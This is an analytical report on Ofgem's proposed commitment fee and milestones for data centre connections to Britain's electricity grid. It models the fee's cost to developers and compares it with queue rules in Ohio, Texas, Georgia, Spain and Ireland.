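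However, the three points for encouraging weak projects to leave seem generous. Once a developer has deposited the money, it forfeits the same amount whether it withdraws now or in five years. If it used a bank guarantee instead, waiting would also postpone the loss. So a developer whose project had gone wrong would have good reason to stay and hope for a buyer. Ofgem accepts that the main effect comes before the developer provides the security. Option 1A would have tied with Option 2 if it had scored one point here instead of three, or if this objective had been given double weight.

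### What the fee would cost a viable project

Ofgem used a financial model of an imaginary 100 MW data centre to test whether the fee would hurt developers who do build. The site costs £950 million and takes two years to construct. Its owner charges a rent of £125 per kilowatt a month and spends £15 on running costs. (Ofgem gives the unit as kilowatt-hours, but only kilowatts fit the results.)

That leaves about £132 million a year, or a little over £122 million after maintenance, which is roughly 13% of the building cost. Adding 2% inflation brings the annual return close to 15%. Ofgem chose the rent and costs to produce about this return. The model forecasts ten years of income, then values later income by assuming steady growth.

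In the model, the developer deposits the fee in cash at the end of 2026 and gets it back, without interest, when the site connects. The cost is the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. In today's money, this is:

cost = F × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^n)

Here F is the fee, r is the annual return investors require and n is the number of years before the refund. Ofgem uses 10.95% for r, an average from developers' answers to NESO.

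At the top of the range, F is £71.25 million. If the site connects at the end of 2035, the developer waits nine years for a refund worth £28 million today, so the deposit costs about £43 million. This matches Ofgem's result, in which the project's net present value (today's value of its future income minus its costs) falls from £127 million to £84 million.

| Connection year | Value with no fee | Value with 2.5% fee | Value with 7.5% fee | Fall in annual return (percentage points) |
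|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £210 million | £205 million | £192 million | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 2032 | £163 million | £153 million | £131 million | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| 2035 | £127 million | £113 million | £84 million | 0.7 to 1.7 |

The formula comes within about £1.5 million of Ofgem's figures in every case.

The fee takes the largest share of value from projects with late connection dates, partly because their deposits are tied up for longer. At a discount rate of 10.95% a year, a refund loses 27% of its value over three years and 61% over nine. Profits from a late project are also further away, so they are worth less today and offset less of the loss. A 7.5% fee takes about 9% of the 2029 project's value but 34% of the 2035 project's.

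This seems hard on developers whose connection dates are late because network companies need years to build new lines. A few respondents to the call for input asked for exemptions where someone else causes a delay. Ofgem has not proposed one for the fee.

Ofgem concludes that a fee in this range would not materially affect viable projects. That conclusion is reasonable at 2.5% but looks optimistic at 7.5% for projects connecting in the 2030s. The hypothetical data centre has a comfortable 14.7% return before the fee. For a 2035 project with a return below roughly 12%, the fee would make an otherwise worthwhile project not worth building.

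The model also assumes that the developer is certain to finish the site, but a genuine project can fail, for example if the council refuses planning permission. If the 2029 project had a one in five chance of forfeiting its deposit, the expected cost of a 7.5% fee would rise from about £19 million to about £30 million.

Ofgem points out that cash is the most expensive way to provide the security. If a bank charged 1.5% a year for a letter of credit, the nine-year cost would be about £6 million, compared with £43 million for using cash. A large technology company could probably get terms like these, but a bank might ask a small developer to deposit most of the sum as cash collateral. The same fee could therefore cost a small developer about seven times as much as a large one. This difference supports some respondents' concern that high fees would favour companies with the most money.

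A shorter queue could make up for the cost of the fee. In Ofgem's model, a project that connects in 2032 with a 7.5% fee is worth £131 million, slightly more than one that connects in 2035 with no fee. Developers therefore gain if the reforms bring their connections forward by about three years at the top rate of 7.5%, or by a little over one year at 2.5%. Time savings of this size seem possible, since the earlier reform brought some generation projects forward by six years on average, but only where weak projects are holding capacity that others can use.

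### Would the fee deter speculative developers?

Ofgem's model covers only a project that gets built, so it cannot show whether the fee would drive out the projects that don't. A rough calculation helps. Suppose a developer plans to sell a 100 MW site with a grid connection and will forfeit the fee if no buyer appears. Leaving aside other costs, the developer breaks even when:

profit from a sale × chance of a sale = fee × chance of no sale

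| Chance of a sale | Profit needed with 2.5% fee | Profit needed with 7.5% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £24 million | £71 million |
| 25% | £71 million | £214 million |
| 10% | £214 million | £641 million |

Even the lowest rate would make projects with little chance of success much less attractive. Whether it would deter a developer with a one in four chance depends on how much a connection adds to the price of a site, and Ofgem has not published an estimate of this. Records of past site sales would be a better basis for choosing the percentage than the return on a hypothetical data centre.

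The fee would be a large financial burden for developers with several sites. A developer that applied for 200 MW at each of five sites, but needed to sell or build only one, would have to secure £237.5 million at the lowest rate and would forfeit £190 million on the other four. Ofgem intends this because it wants developers to reduce their portfolios earlier to what they can afford to build.

### If a place is cheap, why are existing securities so high?

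Ofgem's own figures suggest that a place in the queue is not cheap, although Ofgem describes it that way. In its sample of 19 data centre projects, securities under the present rules averaged 11.2% of the building cost, well above the top rate for the proposed fee. The median was 7.9%, and the range was 0.9% to 46%.

These securities cover network costs, whereas the fee is meant to deter weak projects. Under the current method, called Final Sums, developers of demand projects generally have to secure the full cost of their connection when they accept an offer or shortly afterwards. Developers of power stations and batteries use the User Commitment Methodology, which requires much less security and takes more account of whether other customers could use the same equipment.

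A proposed code change, CMP417, would move demand projects onto the generators' method. For Ofgem's sample, it would reduce the average initial security to 0.2% of building cost. The table shows what each combination would mean for a 100 MW project costing £950 million.

| Arrangement | Share of building cost | Amount to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Present securities, sample average | 11.2% | £106 million |
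| CMP417 securities, sample average | 0.2% | £1.9 million |
| CMP417 securities plus 2.5% fee | 2.7% | £26 million |
| CMP417 securities plus 7.5% fee | 7.7% | £73 million |
| Present securities plus 7.5% fee | 18.7% | £178 million |

On these averages, Ofgem's package would reduce the amount that developers have to secure, even with the highest fee, although Ofgem presents it as raising the cost of a queue place.

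Two points may reconcile this with the claim that a place is cheap. The large securities come only with a connection offer, and many data centres were still waiting for a reformed offer in 2026, so their developers may not have provided the full amount yet. The securities also cover what the network company spends, so a developer that withdraws before construction starts should lose much less than the amount it secured. It would forfeit the whole commitment fee, however, which is the best reason to expect a 2.5% fee to work as a deterrent where an 11.2% security did not.

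The sample may also be unusual, since it covers only 19 of about 315 projects and Ofgem does not explain how it chose them. Ofgem kept the number small because each project's inputs required a separate calculation. It could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing how much money data centre developers have actually provided as security so far. If the total is tens of billions of pounds, the queue tripled despite very large securities, and the case for requiring another is weaker.

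The order of the two reforms matters. The industry panel that oversees the code unanimously recommended CMP417 in July 2026, but Ofgem still had to decide. If the fee came first, developers would face both burdens at once, so a few respondents wanted no fee until CMP417 was in place. If CMP417 came first, developers could hold a place in the queue for about 0.2% of building cost until the fee arrived, making it a bad time to reopen the queue. Introducing the reforms together would avoid both problems.

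Respondents also asked Ofgem to let developers count one payment towards the other. Ofgem refused, because it wants the fee to have its full effect. It has not decided what to do about developers who already owe cancellation charges and leave because of the new fee. Ofgem could refund those charges, since the rules changed after the developers signed, but consumers might then have to pay for work that network companies had already done.

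### The milestones

Ofgem would use the fee to test whether a developer is willing to risk money, and the milestones to test whether the project is making progress. The milestones would apply to more data centres than the fee, including those on distribution networks, and Ofgem favours a threshold of 10 MW of computing load.

Developers would choose between two pathways, one for companies that will run the data centre themselves and one for those that plan to lease or sell it. A project could use both for different parts of a site.

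| Milestone | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| M0.5.Dc | 6 months after signing the connection agreement | Choice of pathway and non-binding evidence of an off-taker, such as a memorandum of understanding |
| M2.Dc | 12 to 30 months before the connection date | A firm order for transformers, switchgear or other electrical equipment with a long delivery time |
| M6.Dc | 9 to 18 months before the connection date | An investment-grade credit rating or legally binding financial support, plus an independently certified design. Developers who will lease or sell also need a binding customer contract |

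The longer periods apply to projects with later connection dates. A developer that missed a deadline or gave false evidence could lose its place and, with it, the commitment fee.

Stronger tests of this kind had more support in February than the fee did, with 86 respondents in favour and six against. Ofgem decided not to add a planning test, after 21 respondents backed a requirement for outline permission and four backed full permission. It also rejected a test of developers' track records, which would have made it harder for new companies to enter the market.

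Splitting the customer evidence into two stages is a sensible answer to the complaint that customers won't commit without a connection date. A memorandum of understanding takes little to obtain, though, so the first milestone will probably stop only the weakest projects.

The later milestones can fall years after a developer signs. For example, a developer that signs at the start of 2027 for a connection at the end of 2035 must show a memorandum by the middle of 2027 and, under the existing rules, begin the planning process by the end of 2031. The next new milestone, for equipment, falls in the middle of 2033, and the developer does not have to prove its finances until the middle of 2034. Most of the capacity in the queue is due after 2030, so for years Ofgem would have to rely almost entirely on the fee to deter speculative projects.

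Ofgem describes M6.Dc as a test that comes before the final investment and construction decisions. In its financial model, however, Ofgem assumes that a data centre takes two years to build. On that assumption, a site due to be ready on its connection date would already be 6 to 15 months into construction at M6.Dc. Some developers may build in stages after they connect, but for the rest the test comes too late to influence the decision to build. If NESO removed a project at that point, another developer would have only 9 to 18 months to use the capacity.

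Some of the tests are also quite easy to pass. Ofgem favours requiring a customer contract for at least 20% of the computing capacity for at least one year. A 500 MW campus costing about £4.75 billion could therefore pass with a one-year contract for a fifth of its capacity. Ofgem considered a 50% requirement, but co-location firms often find customers gradually and might fail it. Requiring a longer contract would probably be a better way to make the test harder. The finance test has a bigger gap, because Ofgem has not yet worked out how much support a project without a credit rating needs.

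### Ways round the rules

Developers would have strong reasons to avoid a fee this large, and some of the possible methods are easier to block than others.

- **Applying for 39 MW.** A 40 MW project would have to secure at least £9.5 million, and a 39 MW project nothing. Ofgem says it will watch for applications just below the threshold and may change it.
- **Hiding the data centre.** A director of every demand project would have to sign a letter stating whether it is a data centre. NESO could end the agreement if the letter was false. Ofgem also thinks that engineers would notice, because a connection's design depends on what it will supply. It has no firm penalty for a data centre that escapes notice until after energisation, though it might disconnect the site.
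- **Applying as something else and switching later.** This seems the most promising method. A developer could hold a place for a hydrogen plant without securing the data centre fee, then convert the project once it had found a customer. It would have to secure the fee at that point and might lose its place in the queue, but only if NESO judged the change to be significant.
- **Choosing the easier pathway.** Developers who say they will run the site themselves never have to show a binding customer contract. They can switch to the other pathway once, and then have six months to provide any missing evidence.

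A firm rule sending any project that becomes a data centre to the back of the queue would make the switch from hydrogen much less attractive. It would also penalise some honest changes of plan, but the risk is real because projects have already switched from batteries to data centres.

### Objections to the July proposals, and the wait for a decision

Reactions in the summer favoured Ofgem's aim more than its method. techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026) called the reforms urgent and the queue arguably the most significant barrier facing data centres. Frontier Economics' *Datacentre Connections* (2026) accepted that speculative projects were a problem, but warned that the proposed solution "risks creating a different problem".

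The law firm Addleshaw Goddard objected that developers might have to secure the fee before they had full land and planning rights, and before they would normally make a final investment decision. The objection about land is weaker for transmission projects, which already need exclusive land rights to get a Gate 2 offer. The objection about planning is stronger, because a developer that applied in good faith and was refused planning permission would forfeit at least £23.75 million on a 100 MW site. Ofgem could refund part of the fee after a refusal, but it would need to stop speculative developers from submitting hopeless applications just to get the refund.

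Slaughter and May, another law firm, predicted "an outright cull" of the queue in *Pay to Stay* (2026), but was less sure how viable projects would fare. Ofgem has not forecast how many projects would leave.

Ofgem planned to choose a specific fee in the autumn and take its decisions later in 2026. It seems not to have announced them by early December. On 20 November, Anthony at GridteamAI was still calling the fee "proposed", and Campbell mentioned no decision when reporting Ofgem's new queue figures on 7 December. Ofgem has said it will publish the non-confidential responses to the July consultation with its decision. Until then, the only official count of opinion is from February, when nobody knew how much the fee would be.

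## What queue fees and connection limits did in other countries

Ofgem has modelled how a fee would affect a developer's profits, but some foreign regulators have already made data centres pay for a place in the queue or limited new connections. The clearest before-and-after case is AEP Ohio, which distributes electricity in much of Ohio, including around Columbus, where the number of data centres is growing fast. Developers had asked it about more than 30 GW of capacity. After it began requiring them to commit to long-term payments in 2025, they signed contracts for 5.6 GW.

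### AEP Ohio's payment commitments

According to the law firm Vorys, AEP Ohio had a moratorium on new data centres in central Ohio from March 2023. In May 2024 it asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), for special terms. POWER Magazine quotes the company's testimony that data centre load in central Ohio had grown from 100 MW in 2020 to about 600 MW in 2024. Over 50 customers had made "inquiries and preliminary requests" for more than 90 sites, totalling over 30,000 MW.

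Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data centre company and a manufacturers' group backed one proposed settlement. AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff and the state's consumer advocate backed a rival proposal. The regulator adopted the second proposal on 9 July 2025 and also told AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium (PUCO, 2025).

The tariff took effect two weeks later. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets these terms for new data centres of 25 MW or more:

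- The developer must control the site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study of the connection.
- The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight more years.
- The customer pays for up to 85% of its contracted capacity every month, even if it uses less. For a 100 MW site, the minimum is 82.5 MW.
- Unless it has a strong credit rating and a lot of cash, the customer provides collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole contract.
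- A customer that cancels before opening, or delays by more than a year, repays everything AEP Ohio has spent on the connection. Once open, it can leave early only after five years at full capacity, by paying three more years of minimum charges.

The total fell sharply once developers had to pay for a study, and again when they had to sign contracts:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Enquiries and preliminary requests, 2024 | more than 30 GW |
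| Total queue in AEP's September 2025 slides | 38 GW |
| Developers paid for a study | 13.0 GW |
| Developers signed contracts by February 2026 | 5.6 GW |

The 38 GW and 13.0 GW come from slides that AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, presented to PJM, the regional grid operator. The last figure comes from a letter to PUCO, and New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* quotes that figure as 5,642 MW.

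AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as PUCO intended. Many of the projects that dropped out probably were speculative, since most of the capacity disappeared when developers had to pay at most $100,000 for a study. That is a small sum for a developer with a serious plan for a 100 MW site, though some developers may have left because they disliked the contract that came next.

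The fall of about 80% in data centre requests at AEP Ohio is a poor guide to Britain because it is measured from enquiries, many of which had built up while the company was refusing new data centres. Projects in Britain's queue already hold connection contracts, and those in the transmission queue have passed a land test. The 57% fall from 13.0 GW to 5.6 GW is a closer comparison because the developers behind the 13.0 GW had paid for a study and controlled their sites. The same percentage fall would cut the 73 GW of data centres that Ofgem counted in July to about 31 GW.

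Even that comparison has a serious weakness, because AEP Ohio exempted data centres that already had contracts. Ofgem wants to apply its fee to existing contract holders, and Ohio's experience doesn't show how they would react. New Project Media puts AEP Ohio's total signed data centre capacity at nearly 18 GW, so about 12 GW came from earlier agreements. AEP Ohio says the exemption could change in a pending rate case.

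### The dispute over Ohio's starting figure

Ohio's manufacturers think AEP Ohio's demand figures were too high from the start. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) covers their criticism, and WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the dispute has gone to the state's highest court.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also disputed the later 13 GW figure. It called some of this "paper demand" and said the total was at least 3.3 GW too high, which implied at most 9.7 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Developers signed for much less, so the manufacturers were right that a paid study was weak evidence of future demand.

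They have an interest in the argument, because high forecasts can raise what other customers pay for power stations and lines. But if the original figure was inflated, part of the fall came from better counting and would have happened without strict payment terms.

The total did not stay low. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose by 22% to 84 GW in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio. That project is nearly twice the size of everything developers had signed under the tariff by February, and almost equal to the most that all of AEP Ohio's customers have drawn together in recent years, about 10.5 GW. Strict terms therefore didn't stop a well-funded developer from asking for a very large connection, and they don't guarantee that the developer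 will use all of it.

### How Ohio's terms compare with Ofgem's fee

Ohio's collateral could be about as large as Ofgem's proposed fee. At an illustrative minimum charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, a 100 MW site with a four-year build-up would owe about $106 million over its 12-year contract. It would have to provide half of that as collateral, about $53 million (£39 million). That is £390,000 per MW, within Ofgem's range of £237,500 to £712,500.

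The main difference is that a British developer would get its security back when the connection went live, while an Ohio customer starts paying minimum charges at that point. Ofgem's fee tests whether developers will finish their connections, but Ohio's tariff also penalises them for booking much more power than they will use. British data centres seem to draw between a fifth and a third of their capacity on average. A site that did this in Ohio could pay for about three times the power it used, so it would have a strong reason to request less capacity.

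A minimum charge could reduce overbooking in Britain too, but it would be hard on co-location firms, which often fill a building over several years. Ohio partly allows for this by letting contracted capacity start at 50% and rise in stages. It also lets a customer transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, as long as it isn't paid for the capacity itself. A ban on such payments would be useful in Britain, where developers can profit from the scarcity of connections.

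### The fees in Spain, Texas and Georgia

Ofgem cites three foreign fees in its July consultation, all well below its own range. The conversions use approximate mid-2026 exchange rates.

| Place | Charge per MW | In pounds | For a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | €40,000 | about £35,000 | £3.5 million |
| Texas (proposed) | $50,000 | about £37,000 | £3.7 million |
| Georgia | about $70,000 | about £52,000 | £5.2 million |
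| Britain (proposed) | £237,500 to £712,500 | | £23.75 million to £71.25 million |

Ofgem's lowest rate is 4.5 to 7 times these charges, and its highest is about 14 to 20 times. The charges work differently and developers may face other costs alongside them, so this doesn't prove that Ofgem's range is too high.

Spain charges a guarantee, which the government raised to €40,000 per MW for power stations in 2018 and extended to large electricity users at the end of 2023. By 2020 Spain still had so many speculative wind and solar projects that it added deadlines for permits and construction. This suggests that a small deposit is not enough on its own, so Ofgem's proposal to use milestones as well as a fee seems sensible.

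Ofgem writes that "the data centre queue impact in Spain has been limited". This could mean that the guarantee had little effect on the queue, which would be evidence for a higher fee, or that data centres had not caused much of a queue in the first place, in which case Spain is very little evidence about fees either way. Ofgem should publish the numbers behind this remark.

Georgia's case is also hard to use as evidence. Ofgem calls the $70,000 figure "apparent" and says the utility bases the charge on the power a customer reserves, but doesn't say whether customers pay once or every year. Nine annual payments would total about £470,000 per MW, in the middle of Ofgem's range, while a single payment would be far below it.

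Georgia also changed other terms at about the same time. An order of 28 January 2025 revised Georgia Power's rules to let the utility set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, so that they would cover more of the costs they cause, according to a filing by Walmart (2025) to Florida's regulator. Ofgem gives no before-and-after figures for Georgia's queue, and the effect of the charge would be difficult to isolate because the two changes came so close together.

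### Texas proposed a fee and then dropped it

In July 2026, Ofgem described the Texan and Georgian fees as relatively recently implemented. But the Texan figure was still a proposal at the time, and regulators softened the rules in September.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, required the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for connecting large electricity users, including a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls its site. The commission published draft rules for new users of 75 MW or more on 12 March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

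Latitude Media's *The multimillion dollar debate over powering data centers in Texas* describes a deposit of $50,000 per MW, half the amount in an earlier draft. One developer complained that a 500 MW project would have to put up $25 million just to learn whether the grid could supply it. At Ofgem's lowest rate, a British project of that size would have to put up more than six times as much, but only after receiving a connection offer.

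The draft also set terms for refunds. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that if a developer withdrew, the utility would cover its costs from the security and keep 80% of what was left. To get a full refund, the customer would have to operate at its contracted peak demand for five years. Like Ohio's minimum charges, this would have discouraged developers from asking for more power than they needed.

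The commission adopted much weaker rules in September. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that it removed a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) gives the abandoned fee as $50,000 per MW. It also reports that a project can now fall two years behind schedule, up from six months in the draft, before the utility has to report the project's capacity as unused. The utility then returns any security left after deducting unpaid bills.

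Reports from the spring describe the $50,000 charge in Texas as a deposit, while reports from September describe a non-refundable fee. The draft may have contained both a $50,000 deposit and a $50,000 fee, so it is unclear how much security developers must still provide. Either way, Ofgem should no longer treat the $50,000 as a current fee.

### The Texan queue and the power to cut supply

Texas's queue grew much faster than Britain's while the commission was writing these rules. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that requests under study rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025. (The article gives the year as 2026, but this must be a misprint, because the queue was already far larger by then.) By mid-2026, large users had asked for more than 438 GW, and nearly 90% of the requests were from data centres, according to ERCOT (2026), which runs the grid for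 most of Texas.

The queue was about five times the state's record peak demand of 85.5 GW. Britain's data centre queue is about 1.6 times the country's peak demand last winter.

Such a large queue can also distort forecasts. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, more than four times the record, with over 250 GW from large projects. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports this forecast and says ERCOT had designed its connection process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025.

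No fee of $50,000 per MW was in force while the queue grew, so the growth doesn't show that such a fee would fail to deter developers. But announcing tougher rules long before they took effect did not stop the queue from growing, and some developers may even have applied early to avoid them. Britain has so far avoided this problem on the transmission network by keeping the queue closed.

A fall in the Texan queue now would also be hard to attribute to the new rules, because any of three other changes could remove more projects than a financial charge. In June 2026 the commission approved a process that starts with a group of projects called "Batch Zero" (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). In August the governor ordered an audit of every data centre request. Developers that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and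 effects on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Novaknown also reports a pause in new data centre connections.

Texas went further than Ofgem has on flexible demand. Under Senate Bill 6, large users must disclose whether they have backup generators that could supply at least half of their site's demand. According to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*, ERCOT can order users with such generators to run them or cut their demand once it has used every service available in the market. The law also requires users that connect from 2026 to have equipment that lets utilities cut their supply during an emergency.

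This resembles the compulsory backstop that Ofgem is considering. The size of the Texan queue suggests that the prospect of occasional cuts deters few developers from applying, although building is a much bigger commitment. Texan developers may also rely on diesel or gas generators, which would be less attractive in Britain because of their emissions.

### Ireland's limits on new connections

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024*. The equivalent share in Great Britain is about 2%.

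Many of Ireland's data centres are around Dublin, where the network has little spare capacity. In November 2021 the Irish regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told network companies to assess new data centres on where they were, whether they could generate as much power as they used, and whether they could reduce demand when asked. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, indicated it was unlikely to offer new data centre connections in the Dublin area until about 2028. People often called this a moratorium, though the regulator had not formally banned new connections.

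Irish data centres' electricity use still rose, from about 4 TWh in 2021 to about 7 TWh in 2024, though growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024. The limits applied to new connections, so data centres that already had contracts could keep adding servers and drawing more of the power they had booked.

This supports Ofgem's plan to apply its fee to projects already in the queue, since a rule for new applicants alone would not affect those projects' contracts.

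The investment Ireland lost is much harder to measure. Some developers turned to the gas network for their power, as some have in Britain. In August 2024 the local council refused Google permission for another data centre in west Dublin, partly because of the lack of grid capacity. Companies may have built elsewhere in Europe instead, but they don't usually say which country they would have chosen if they could have connected faster there.

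In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that gives developers a way to connect. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full connection capacity. It must also meet 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, and has about six years to reach that level.

Unlike Ofgem's fee, the Irish policy addresses the risk that even a genuine data centre could leave the country short of power on a cold, windless evening. But it costs developers far more than a returnable deposit, and they will often have to build a gas power station to match their full capacity. It is too early to know how many developers will accept these terms.

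### Did the missing projects go elsewhere?

Records rarely show why a project left a queue. The developer may never have had a customer, may have taken its customer to another state, or may have planned a real data centre but failed to raise the collateral. AEP Ohio's figures don't separate these cases, so they don't support calling all of the missing capacity speculative.

Utility Dive reports that AEP's Texas business had letters of agreement for 36 GW of large loads early in 2026, up from 13 GW the previous autumn. Some of that demand could have come from developers who gave up on Ohio, but AEP has not said so, and Texas was attracting huge numbers of projects anyway.

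Duplicate applications also make withdrawals harder to interpret. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data centre and applies in Ohio, Texas and Georgia. It builds in Texas and withdraws from the other two. Ohio has lost a real project, but two of the three applications would have been withdrawn wherever the developer built. In a count of withdrawals, these look the same as one from a landowner who gave up on selling a site.

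Developers in Britain would find it harder to avoid the fee by moving to another region, because the same fee would apply across England, Scotland and Wales. A developer that did leave would probably take its investment abroad. Ohio's regulators could worry less about developers leaving, since a data centre in a neighbouring state can serve many of the same customers. One Ohio commissioner described the tariff as a response to a challenge "specific to central Ohio's rapid data center growth", according to minutes from PUCO (2025).

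Ofgem could find out more than its American counterparts have by asking each developer that leaves the queue whether it had a customer, whether it is keeping another British site, and whether it plans to build abroad. Ofgem would need to check answers from developers that had just lost a deposit, which it could do by comparing them with company records and following the largest projects for a year or two. If most of the developers that left had customers, Ofgem would have good reason to lower the fee.
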